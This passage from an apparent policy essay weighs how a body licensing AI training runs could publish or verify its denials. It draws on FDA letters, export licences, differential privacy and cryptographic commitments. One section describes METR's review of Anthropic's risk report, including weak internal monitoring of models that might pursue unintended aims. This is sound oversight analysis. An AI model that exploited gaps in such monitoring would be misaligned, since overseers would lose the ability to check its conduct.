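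The FDA had presented this same effect as a benefit, hoping that published letters would help developers avoid "blind alleys". The dispute is also about what counts as confidential. Good Science Project's *FDA and Improved Transparency* argues that none of the petition's examples makes sense. D's entry would give rivals very little to exploit, because it would mainly show that the body enforces a rule everyone can already read.

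The company mainly wanted FDA to warn companies before publishing their letters and to give them ten days to object. Even though it wanted the reasons for refusals kept from the public, it asked FDA to "explain its reasoning" to the company in writing if FDA overruled an objection, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters*.

FDA stopped publishing complete response letters (CRLs) soon after the petition arrived. Fierce Biotech reported in July 2026 that a government spokesperson had confirmed the pause. Days later the agency posted 14 more letters, and the spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that it would continue to publish "appropriately redacted" ones. BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026) reported that the administration planned to propose a rule in October to give the practice the legal basis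 it had lacked. On 2 October, a senior official restated the agency's commitment to openness in FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). But on 12 November, Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) reported that the disclosures appeared to have stopped again.

It is too early to know whether publishing the letters made FDA more consistent or helped other developers. The on-and-off publication shows how easily an agency can abandon a practice that its rules don't require. Marty Makary, the commissioner who championed the letters, had left by the summer of 2026. A body that approves AI jobs would do better to state in its founding rules what it will publish about a denial. It could also avoid much of the redaction that worried Gottlieb by writing a short public finding when it decides, while staff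 know which details are sensitive.

### Objections to publishing reasons

The petition also argued that a published refusal can damage a company's reputation so badly that it loses its backers and gives up on a drug it could have fixed. Dickos and Butler, who are lawyers, had themselves called the letters one-sided. That complaint is fair, but the body could address much of it by publishing the applicant's reply next to its own finding. It should also check the facts with the applicant before publishing. If staff could really read 95% of D's data, the company should be able to correct the figure then.

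Publishing the reasons for denials will also harm companies that have misled investors. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns that shareholders who sue may now compare a company's statements with FDA's letter. An honest company has less to fear from that comparison, but it would still have to pay to defend itself if sued.

Publishing the reasons might also discourage applications or encourage applicants to withdraw before a refusal. Evidence from Canada suggests that secrecy about the reasons doesn't prevent withdrawals. *New drug submissions in Canada* examined 272 new medicines that the regulator considered between December 2015 and the end of 2022. The regulator did not approve 15 of them. Companies had withdrawn 13 of those, so a list of formal refusals would have included only two. Eleven of the 13 withdrawals came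 after officials found deficiencies that would have prevented approval, and the regulator generally gave the public few or no details of those deficiencies.

The Canadian figures show that the body should publish reasons for withdrawals as well as denials, at least when staff had already told the applicant about a serious problem. Otherwise an applicant could keep D's 85% out of the register by withdrawing the day before the decision. The figures don't show whether publishing more would have made withdrawals even more common. Europe's drug regulator has to publish its reasons for refusing a drug, according to Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015), so publishing reasons for refusals is at least compatible with a working approval system.

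Staff who know that outsiders will read their reasons may write boilerplate. "The applicant did not provide access sufficient for the purposes of the review" would fit any denial on this ground, and readers would learn no more from it than from the code. A simple remedy is to require at least one fact from the case, such as the 85%. Researchers could get some evidence of how serious this problem is by checking whether the letters the FDA wrote after September 2025 are vaguer than the older ones, which it expected to stay confidential.

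The hardest objection to answer is that staff might invent reasons. An inspector who wanted to protect a domestic company could deny its rival for "insufficient access to data." It is hard to measure how often this happens, since a well-chosen false reason looks like a true one. Asking for a specific finding instead of a code makes lying riskier, because the applicant knows how much access it gave and can produce the access log. An inspector could still use a true but minor fault as a pretext, and the best way to expose that is to compare the denied application with approved ones that had the same fault.

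Staff might also invent a reason, with good intentions, to hide a hazard. This would be a mistake, and a broad code would be better because it would at least be true. If the university behind B discovered that the body had published a false reason for denying the job, readers would have grounds to doubt every other reason in the register.

### Exemptions for a banned pesticide

For about two decades, an international committee under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has published its assessments of individual requests for exemptions from the phase-out of methyl bromide. Farmers used this gas to kill pests in soil, but it damages ozone. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005, and developing countries by 2015. A government can request an exemption for a critical use, broadly one for which growers have no technically and economically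 feasible alternative.

TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2024) sets out the rules a committee of experts follows when it assesses each request. The committee can recommend a request that meets all the criteria, and recommends against one that does not meet them. If a request meets only some of the criteria, the committee can recommend a smaller amount, or mark the request "unable to assess" and ask the government for more information. It must then reassess the request. The member states make the final decision.

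The most recent request in the 2024 report came from Canada, for a nursery that grows strawberry plants.

| Field | Published entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Fumigating soil before planting at a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island |
| Amount approved for 2024 | 3.857 tonnes |
| Amount requested for 2025 | 2.850 tonnes |
| Canada's stocks at the end of 2023 | None |
| Committee's interim recommendation | 2.850 tonnes |
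| States' final decision | 2.85 tonnes |

A reader can work out much of the reasoning. The committee recommended the full amount, so under its own rules it must have judged that the request met the criteria. Canada had no stocks that the nursery could use instead and was asking for 26% less than the year before. The Ozone Secretariat published the final decision, so readers can also see that the states followed the experts' advice.

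The committee's figures also cover earlier years, including some when Canada was allowed less than it requested. For 2023, Canada asked for 5.017 tonnes and the states allowed 4.65, about 7% less. The report names all eighteen committee members and their countries, and the committee asks them to update their declarations of interest.

The report's summary gives the nursery's location and use but not the grower's name or finances. It mentions no request for confidentiality, so these details may have been left out to protect commercial secrets or just because they weren't needed. A local reader could probably identify the grower from the island and crop named in the entry.

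An approving body could borrow the "unable to assess" label for D. Staff who can't read 15% of the data don't know whether the model would be dangerous, so this label is more accurate than "denied", which suggests they reached a verdict. It is also less damaging to the company, which would know from it what to do next. But a case with this label would need a deadline, like any other pending case.

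The precedent is encouraging, but it was an easy case because a strawberry nursery has few secrets that could hurt anyone. The number of requests also fell from more than 140 for 2005 to one for 2025, so recent assessments have required much less work. The published reasons cover only governments that apply, and only those governments have to report their stocks of methyl bromide. The committee thinks other countries may hold about 1,000 tonnes, roughly 350 times Canada's request. An AI register could similarly give careful reasons for every denial and still miss most of the computing that matters if other operators never had to apply.

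### Do reviewers conform when outsiders are watching?

Reviewers might also make worse decisions because they expect the public to see them. In a theory the economist Andrea Prat proposed in 2005, an expert wants to look competent but is not sure of being so. If observers can see the expert's decisions, the expert may ignore private evidence and do what observers expect a competent person to do.

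An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive works. Suppose everyone knows that nine in ten applications to train language models are safe. Half of the inspectors always judge correctly, and the other half are right only 70% of the time. The better inspectors refuse 10% of applications, while the weaker ones refuse 34%, mostly by mistake. An observer who sees only the decision should therefore think there is a 23% chance that a refusal came from a better inspector, compared with 58% for an approval. This gives an inspector who cares about reputation a reason to approve even after seeing signs of danger, although about 39% of those signs are real in this example.

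The same pressure could lead inspectors to refuse biology models too often, since observers may expect those models to be dangerous. An inspector's reputation could suffer if an approved model turned out to be dangerous, but nobody would discover that a refused model was safe, because nobody trains it. Publishing the finding behind a refusal may help, since observers could then judge the evidence as well as the outcome. If the theory is right, publishing only outcomes and inspectors' names could lead to worse decisions than publishing the reasons too.

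Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, tested the theory on the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Staff had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had transcribed the tapes before erasing them and kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts and soon decided to publish all future ones with a five-year delay. The researchers could therefore compare what members said when they thought their discussions were private with what they said once they knew the transcripts would be published.

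Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". He was partly right. Meetings became less interactive and more scripted, and members used more numbers. But the economy was also changing, which could have altered the discussion. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members have less established reputations, so the theory predicts that publication will affect them more.

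It did, in two opposite ways. In the first part of each meeting, where members present analysis they have prepared, the newer members used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics, which suggests they were working harder. In the second part, where members debate what to do and speak more spontaneously, the newer members interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language, which looks like conformity.

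To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence by how much colleagues later talked about the topics that member had raised. After publication began, newer members became more influential, particularly over Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the benefit of better preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity. The evidence is indirect, because greater influence over the topics of discussion does not necessarily lead to better interest-rate decisions.

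Voting records are more worrying. The committee includes governors, who sit on the Federal Reserve's central board, and presidents of its regional banks. Figures from Calomiris (2020) imply that governors dissented 204 times between 1957 and 1993, but only four times in the following twenty years. Calomiris thinks members now settle embarrassing disagreements before the meeting. But the presidents dissented 72 times in those twenty years, only a little less often than before. Since both groups knew the transcripts would become public, publication alone can't explain why only the governors almost stopped dissenting.

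These results support publishing a finding for each denial while keeping the reviewers' discussion private. Publication seems to improve prepared work such as findings, but members became more cautious in debate. Germany's constitutional court made a similar distinction when it protected ministers' discussions about arms exports.

However, keeping the discussion from the public would not free the MIRI draft's inspectors from pressure. American and Chinese inspectors depend mainly on their own governments for their careers. If an inspector hesitated to approve a rival country's model, or to refuse one from their own country, the most likely cause would be pressure from their government, which would see the file even if the public did not.

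## How much protection do delay, broad categories and totals give?

The body could delay publishing its records, because a finding that would help a rival on the day of the decision may be useless to it a year later. It could also publish immediately but replace exact figures with broad categories or give only totals, which may be safe to release. All three methods also make favoritism harder to detect.

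### The 18-month rule for patents

The US patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted a patent, which took about three years. In 1999 Congress required it to publish most applications 18 months after the first filing. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had warned that the legislation would badly damage small inventors. As a concession, Congress let applicants opt out of early publication if they weren't seeking a patent abroad.

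Few patent applicants chose secrecy when they could. Two economists studied 1.81 million applications that led to patents, and NYU Stern, New York University's business school, reported that 93% of applicants chose to publish before they received the patent. That figure is a little misleading, because about half of the applicants were also filing abroad and had no choice. Of those who had a choice, about 85% still published. Small American inventors chose secrecy about as often as large American companies, and only one of the small inventors' 198 most heavily cited patents came from an application kept secret.

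Publishing early can help inventors attract investors and warn off rivals, and Kadowaki and Nagaoka (2024), in *Early Disclosure and Patent Value*, point out that it also establishes early that the inventor was first. An AI developer would get no exclusive rights from appearing in a register. Inventors who care most about secrecy can also avoid the patent system, while a developer who needs permission has to apply. The 85% therefore probably overstates how willing AI developers would be.

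Earlier publication seems to have helped innovation. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared American patents with "twin" European patents that the new law did not affect. After the law took effect, later inventors cited the American patents more often and sooner, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. Highly similar patents overlapped less than before, which suggests that inventors were using the publications to avoid duplicating each other's work. The working-paper version also reported that companies whose waits for patents were one standard deviation longer increased their research spending by 4%.

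These benefits came from publishing about a year and a half sooner, so they are evidence against long delays. *Patent publication default rules*, a 2012 blog post, argues that even an 18-month delay limits what researchers can learn about cutting-edge technology.

### How long should an AI register wait?

The leading AI companies now release new models every few months. If a company releases one every four months, an 18-month delay would hide a training run until the company had released about four newer models. The developer that submitted Application A, for a language model, would need a much shorter delay. Approval took 20 days, and training would take about two weeks. With two months of testing, the model could be on sale about three months after the company applied, and the training start date would then be of little use to competitors.

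The body could publish Application A's dates when the model goes on sale, or six months after filing if that comes first. The six-month limit covers models that never go on sale. A delay gives much less protection for Application B, the university's biology model, because a method that could help someone design a pathogen may be just as dangerous in 18 months.

The main drawback of a delay, for anyone looking for favoritism, is that they get the evidence only after the favored company has used its advantage. Suppose two companies apply to train similar models on 1 January. The body approves one after 20 days and the other after 75. If it publishes each record 18 months after the decision, nobody can compare the two until September of the following year. By then the slower company may have lost its customers or investors, and the officials responsible may have moved on.

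A delayed record can still discourage favoritism if officials know it will be published. The Federal Reserve waited five years to publish its transcripts, yet its newer members changed how they prepared and spoke. Delay also eventually gives outsiders the whole record, which broad categories and totals do not.

The delay should run from the filing date, as it does for patents. If it ran from the decision, an application that officials never decided would never appear. Some British export licence applications have gone undecided for more than two years. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Israel export control licensing data* (2026), 168 applications involving exports to Israel were still in progress at the end of February 2026, and some of them dated from before 7 October 2023.

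Applicants could also use the delay to hide a case by withdrawing it before publication. American inventors can keep a patent application secret if they abandon it before the 18 months are up. If an approving body copied this rule, the public record would omit many withdrawals, including those made after a hint of refusal. The body should publish every application on schedule, including those that have been withdrawn.

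Delays can also grow for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The British government aims to publish its quarterly export licence figures about four months after each quarter ends. The Department for Business and Trade's *Strategic export controls* explains that the department needs time to check the data, and that real-time publication could let competitors track one another's licences. But Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Trade relating to export licensing* (2026), a summary of a minister's letter to Parliament, reports that the lag had reached eight and a half months in 2024, partly because of a change of computer system. The government released newer figures faster when it wanted to, publishing the Israel data about seven weeks after the period it covered.

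### Bands in place of exact figures

The body could publish sooner if it made the entries less precise. The table shows what A's entry might look like, with invented dates.

| Field | Exact entry | Broad entry | What rivals can no longer tell | What people checking for favoritism can no longer tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 5×10^23 FLOP | 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Whether the run cost nearer $0.14 million or $1.4 million | Whether another run was within a factor of two |
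| Dates | Filed 5 January, approved 25 January | Filed and approved in the first quarter | The likely month of release | How long the company waited |
| Purpose | Train a general language model | Language | Very little | Whether a translation model is a fair comparison |

The dates lose the most detail because they are reported only by quarter. An application filed on 5 January and approved on 21 March would have the same entry as A, although the applicant waited 75 days instead of 20. An application filed on 20 March and approved on 9 April also took 20 days, but it would look slower than either because it was approved in the second quarter.

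The body can publish how long each applicant waited for a decision instead of the dates. Readers could then compare applicants, but a rival couldn't tell from "20 days" when training will finish. The body would have to publish entries in quarterly batches, since the day an entry appeared could otherwise reveal the date of the decision.

The body also needs to define the wait carefully. Britain has been running two licensing systems that count processing time differently. In an example from the Department for Business and Trade, an application arrives on Monday, officials ask for information on Tuesday, the applicant replies on Wednesday evening and the licence comes on Friday. The old system counts three working days and the new system counts one. The new system also restarts the count if the applicant amends the application, so an official who wanted to hide a slow case could ask for a trivial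 amendment just before deciding it.

Size bands can separate similar runs and group dissimilar ones. Runs of 9×10^22 and 1.1×10^23 FLOP would fall into different bands, while A shares its band with runs almost five times smaller. Narrower bands would allow better comparisons but also better estimates of cost. One compromise is to publish the band at first and the exact figure after the delay.

Purposes are harder to sort into categories, because someone has to choose the label. British officials describe exports with phrases from an agreed list, such as "components for sporting shotguns", so as not to reveal the design. The Department for Business and Trade admits that these labels are more subjective than its formal control codes. An official who approves AI jobs could exploit that by putting a favored company's biology model under "medicine" and its rival's under "biological sequences",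 so that nobody would think to compare them. Fixed definitions would make this harder.

### Who owns an unnamed entry?

Broad categories are often meant to let a body publish a decision without naming the applicant. They hide the applicant's identity only if the published entry could describe enough applicants.

Suppose a body whose limit is higher than the MIRI draft's publishes this: "One training run, above 10^26 FLOP, refused, first quarter." At 40% of their rated speed, 100,000 H100s would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, while a thousand would need nearly eight years. If only companies X and Y have enough chips, the public has an even chance of guessing which one the body refused. If it was Y, X can be certain of that, because X knows that it wasn't refused itself.

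The missing name therefore hides the refusal from the public but not from Y's closest competitor. More generally, if k companies could have made an entry, each of the others can rule itself out, leaving k − 1 candidates. Unless it has other clues, a rival will guess correctly half the time when there are three companies and one time in nine when there are ten.

Even a large group gives no protection if the body treats all its members alike. If five companies apply to train models above 10^26 FLOP and the register shows five unnamed refusals, anyone who knows which companies applied can tell that each was refused.

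The body could widen the band to "above 10^24 FLOP", which might cover dozens of developers. But outsiders would then have to compare Y's run with runs a hundred times smaller, so a difference in treatment would prove very little.

### Britain's export licence totals

The British government requires exporters to get a licence to sell weapons and certain civilian goods with military uses, and it publishes totals of its licensing decisions. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026), officials made 10,921 decisions on standard licences in 2025 and refused 501, or about 5%. The *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives totals for each ground for refusal and explains that the quarterly tables show how many licences officials issued, refused or revoked for each destination.

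An outsider can use these tables to check whether officials refuse exports to one country more often than to another, but not whether they favor one exporter over another, because the tables don't name exporters. The researchers who tested the American tariff programme for political favors could not have done so with British data.

The tables by destination also leave out withdrawn applications. In 2025, exporters withdrew or officials stopped 1,226 applications for standard licences, more than twice the number refused. The annual report gives that total, but readers of the tables could not tell whether most of those cases concerned a single country.

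People who have asked for the names have had less and less success. The Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British pressure group, obtained lists of applicants through freedom-of-information requests, but CAAT's *UK Export Licence Data* says the group has complete results only for 2008 to 2015 and can't reliably match the companies to particular licences. ICO's *Department for International Trade* (2018) covers a request about military exports in 2016. The government had released all the applicants' names but withheld the destinations and types of goods, and the Information Commissioner, who rules on such disputes, agreed that it could withhold them.

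By 2025 the Commissioner was treating company names as confidential. ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2025) dealt with about 30 licences for military exports to Israel that the government had suspended. The Commissioner let the government refuse even to confirm whether five named companies held any of them. Officials had argued that the public needs to know that the government acted lawfully, but not which companies were involved. That may be a fair answer on whether the exports were legal, but it doesn't address whether officials treated the companies equally.

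In June 2026 a parliamentary committee asked the government to publish data for each company, including refusals, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Minister of State for Trade relating to arms exports* (2026). The minister replied that officials should publish what they can while respecting exporters' commercial secrets.

Names sometimes become public anyway. A question to ministers in March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Standard Individual Export Licences* (2026), identified Thales UK as the exporter on a licence for Israel issued on 26 November 2024. It is unclear how the questioner knew.

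### Subtracting one total from another

Totals can also give away individual cases. Suppose an approving body publishes running totals for biology models every quarter, as in this invented example.

| | End of March | End of June | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| FLOP of all refused runs | 3.1×10^23 | 3.5×10^23 | 4×10^22 |

Between April and June, the body refused one biology model of 4×10^22 FLOP, which is the exact size of B. If the university had told a local newspaper about its plans, any reader with the two tables could work out that the body had refused the university's request. Publishing B's size as a band would not have hidden it, because readers can calculate the exact figure from the totals.

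Publishing separate counts for each quarter instead of running totals would prevent this subtraction, but readers can also subtract one table from another for the same period. CAAT does this with the British data to estimate what the government's new licensing system contains. From 2023 the government left decisions made in that system out of its searchable public database but still counted them in its quarterly statistics.

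Some of the groups that subtraction isolates are very small. The Department for Business and Trade reports that the new system produced only three refusals in the first quarter of 2023. But CAAT says that the licences it recovers have imprecise dates and often come in bundles that it can't separate. In early 2024 the government stopped including the new system's licences in most of its detailed tables, which would have made subtraction harder.

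Small totals may reveal details of individual decisions even without subtraction. Between August 2025 and February 2026, British officials refused ten applications involving Israel. The Department for Business and Trade explained that nine covered items for use in military operations in Gaza and that it refused one "on a separate basis". The exporter in that one case would recognise itself and learn why officials had refused the other nine.

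Changes in a total can also prompt questions about individual cases. The value of British licences for Israel rose between two of the government's releases, and the parliamentary committee asked why. According to Beyond the Vote, the minister explained that the increase included a single £68 million licence for cystic fibrosis medicine. The government was probably glad to disclose this, since medicine is easy to defend. If the licence had been for something more sensitive, the minister would have had to choose between revealing it and leaving the rise unexplained.

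### Adding random noise to the counts

Differential privacy is a mathematical way to limit what anyone can learn about a single case from published statistics. The body adds a random number to each count before publishing it, so readers can't be sure whether a particular case is included.

Imagine two versions of the body's files that are identical except that one includes B's refusal and the other doesn't. The method satisfies differential privacy if, for every possible set of published results,

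P(result with B) ≤ e^ε × P(result without B)

and the same holds with the two versions swapped. P means probability, and ε (epsilon) is a privacy parameter that the body chooses. A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with B as without it. If a reader thought there was a 50% chance that the body had refused B, the published count could raise that to at most 62% or lower it to 38%.

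The usual method for a simple count is to add noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, which makes small errors common and large ones rare. Adding or removing one case changes the count by one, so the noise must have a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, which is about 2.8 when ε is 0.5. This standard deviation is the same whether the true count is large or small.

| True number of refusals | Range containing 95% of published figures | Noise as a share of the count |
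|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 to 9 | 94% |
| 10 | 4 to 16 | 28% |
| 40 | 34 to 46 | 7% |

A published figure based on 40 refusals is still fairly informative, but one based on three is almost useless and would be zero or less about one time in nine. If the body refused three applications from bloc X and six from bloc Y, the published counts would wrongly show more refusals for X about one time in five.

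Noise protects against subtraction. If the body added separate noise to the totals of 7 and 8 in the earlier example, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of 4, and nobody could confidently detect one extra refusal. The body would also have to add much more noise to the FLOP totals, because one large run can change them greatly.

Each further release about the same cases weakens the protection. If the body published the same count ten times with new noise each time, readers could average the results and reduce the standard deviation from 2.8 to 0.9. In the worst case, ten releases at ε = 0.5 protect B only as well as one release at ε = 5, which allows a result to be 148 times as likely with B as without it. The body should therefore add noise to each count once, reuse the result, and limit the number of different tables it publishes.

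The calculation also assumes that the noise has to hide only one application. If a company might have filed ten, hiding whether it took part at all requires ten times as much noise. The standard deviation would then be 28, large enough to make even a count of 40 unreliable.

Noise also lets dishonest officials hide small changes to the figures. If they lowered the number of refusals for one bloc by two, outsiders couldn't tell the change from random error.

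### Matching the method to the field

Delaying publication suits a field that soon stops being sensitive, but a field that stays dangerous to publish needs to be reported as a broad category or a total.

| Information | Most suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates of training | Delay until release, with a limit of about six months | Outsiders may learn of a problem too late |
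| Length of the wait for a decision | Publish the exact number of days in a quarterly batch | Officials may restart the count |
| FLOP | Band first, exact figure later | Bands make matching less accurate |
| Purpose and data type | Fixed categories | Officials choose the label |
| Applicant's name, if the project is secret | Delay | Rivals may guess it sooner |
| Reasons that point to a hazard | Broad code, with no automatic date for release | Outsiders can't check the reasoning |
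| Exempt military jobs | Totals covering many jobs, perhaps with noise | Hides how the body treated each state |

None of these methods works well for the largest training runs. Suppose X and Y are the only companies able to train a model above 10^26 FLOP, and in one year the body approves three of X's runs and refuses Y's only application. If the body delays the entry, the public has to wait, but X may still notice that Y hasn't released a model. If it publishes the entry without a name, or publishes only a total of one refusal, X knows that Y was refused. With noise at ε = 0.5, the published total would usually be between −5 and 7, which would hide Y's refusal but also hide that the body had approved all of X's runs and none of Y's.

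If there were forty companies and hundreds of decisions a year, the body could hide Y among similar applicants and still let outsiders compare groups. But with only two companies, outsiders would need to know about Y's refusal to detect favoritism, and Y may want to keep that refusal from X. The body can either publish the refusal and accept that X will recognise it, or leave it out of the register.

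## Can a secret decision be checked without publishing it?

If X would recognise Y's refusal in any register, the body may decide to leave the refusal out. Someone still has to check that X and Y got the same treatment. An auditor could read both files in confidence and publish only a conclusion. The body could also publish cryptographic fingerprints of its secret records, which would let outsiders check certain facts about the records without reading them.

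### What METR could tell the public about Anthropic

AI companies have recently begun letting outsiders read material that the public can't see. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, omits some material from the internal version. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read the internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended.

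Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, though more because the models weren't capable enough than because of the company's safeguards. They also disclosed that examples missing from the public version had led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of what its models do inside the company was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Readers therefore learned that the hidden evidence was unfavorable and what subject it concerned. Anthropic's public report has an appendix on its monitoring, so readers could also see how the checks were meant to work. But they had to trust METR's judgment, because they couldn't learn what the examples were, how serious they were, or whether another expert would have drawn the same conclusion from them.

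METR in turn had to trust Anthropic for the facts, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but METR at least told readers that Anthropic had cut nothing.

METR had much better access for its next project. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

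Anthropic's cuts to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) left readers with the main conclusions but not most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. The terms let METR disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether any finding depended heavily on the removed information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

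A reader with full access can also notice when a public statement is accurate but uninformative. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. An approving body's reason codes could mislead in the same way.

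### What an auditor of approvals would need

An auditor who looks for favoritism among approvals needs more than METR had in either project.

| | METR's October review | METR's November assessment | An auditor of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The company's internal report | Internal data and interviews | Any decision record, message or access log, chosen by the auditor |
| Power to cut the auditor's text | The company could veto or redact | The company could redact non-public information | The body may request cuts, and an outside judge or panel decides |
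| What the auditor may disclose about cuts | METR reported that there were none | Whether the company made cuts, and whether findings depended on them | The same, plus the number of cuts and the ground for each |

The auditor has to choose the files, because staff who choose them can leave out the embarrassing ones. The auditor should also have access to applicants. The university behind Application B may have emails showing that an inspector raised a new objection every time it answered the last one, and the body's file might not include those emails.

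A team of the size METR sent to Anthropic has about 138 person-days in eleven weeks, enough to read about 70 files at two days each. Suppose the body keeps 200 decisions secret in a year and five of them are improper. A random sample of 70 would include at least one of the five 89% of the time, though the auditor would still have to recognise that it was improper. If only one of the 200 were improper, the sample would miss it about two times in three.

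The right to publish matters most when the auditor and the body disagree. One safeguard is to require the auditor to state every year, in fixed wording, whether it saw everything it asked for and whether its conclusions rest on evidence it can't discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a one-sentence version, which states that, except where noted, the companies had held back nothing important to the conclusions. If readers expect the statement each year, its absence will warn them even if the auditor isn't allowed to explain why it is missing.

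### How an auditor can be captured

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR could not do that job. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in the same building as some of them. Gyges thinks the rules that bind accountants would probably force METR to step aside. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

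METR has since criticised the monitoring and written in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. Social ties evidently didn't prevent criticism. But the objection about authority still stands, because an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften the next report, whereas bank supervisors don't need the bank's permission to stay.

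Who appoints the auditor could determine whether an audit of an approving body can be trusted. If the two governments that control the MIRI draft's Council also chose the auditor, they could pick someone who would overlook favors to both. States without a seat on the Council should have a large say in the choice.

A single long term, perhaps six years, would be better for the auditor than short renewable ones, because an auditor who hopes for reappointment has to please whoever grants it. Removing the auditor early should require a vote that includes non-Council states, and grounds stated in advance. The body should not be able to cut the auditor's budget, and the auditor should be barred from working for any applicant for some years after the term ends. Even with these rules, an auditor who works with the same inspectors for six years may become less impartial. A second auditor who rechecks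 a few of the same files would help to reveal this.

The public still has to take the word of even a well-protected auditor, as it does with a closed parliamentary committee. Cryptography can reduce how much the public has to take on trust.

### Fixing a record without revealing it

A body can commit to a decision on the day it makes it and keep the contents secret for years. For Application B, it would go through these steps:

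1. Staff complete the record and add a long string of random characters.
2. They put both through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the record produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same one.
3. They publish the fingerprint, which is the commitment, and keep the record and the random string.
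4. To open the entry later, they publish the record and the string. Anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and see whether it matches.

The random string is essential because records are easy to guess. Without it, if ten companies could have applied and there are seven possible outcomes, a rival could compute all 70 fingerprints and look for the one in the log. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a system built for secret court orders that uses a random string of 256 bits. A rival would have to guess that string as well as the record, which is infeasible.

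The body can also commit to each field separately. It could then open B's filing and decision dates after six months and keep the reasons secret.

Some secrets about pathogens may need to last for decades, and computers may be able to break today's cryptography by then. Frankle and colleagues note that even unlimited computing power couldn't reveal the contents of certain commitments. But someone with enough computing power could make such a commitment appear to match a false record, so the body has to decide whether exposure or forgery is the worse risk.

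Separate fingerprints don't stop the body from deleting an awkward one. It can prevent this by chaining them. If c is the commitment to the newest entry, the body calculates

new log fingerprint = hash(previous log fingerprint, c)

and publishes the result. Suppose the log has 90 entries and an official secretly replaces number 40. The log fingerprint changes at that point and at each of the 50 entries after it. Anyone who saved a later fingerprint, such as a newspaper that printed it, can tell that somebody has altered the log.

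The official could instead keep two logs and show different ones to different readers. To catch this, readers have to compare the fingerprints they received. Governments, applicants and journalists could each publish the latest one they have every week.

A more serious weakness of commitments in practice is that the body can refuse to open an entry or claim to have lost the random string. The auditor should therefore hold a copy of every string, and each applicant should receive the string for its own record. B's university could then prove what the body had decided without the body's permission.

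### Proving that a rule was followed

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, a colour-blind friend holds a red ball and a green ball and doubts that they differ. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you tell her whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, she is convinced that the balls differ, but she still doesn't know which one is red.

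Modern systems pack the equivalent of those 20 rounds into a short file that anybody can check later. The statement being proved is usually about a secret record behind a published commitment, such as "the FLOP figure in this entry is below 10^24". Formally, the prover shows that there is a secret w that, together with the public facts x, satisfies a stated rule, and reveals nothing else about w.

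This could help with Application D, which staff refused because they could read only 85% of its training data. The body could prove that every application it approved that year gave staff more access than D did, without showing anyone's percentage. If it had approved an application that gave access to only 70%, the body couldn't produce a valid proof. An outsider would learn about the unequal treatment from the missing proof, without any applicant revealing anything about its data.

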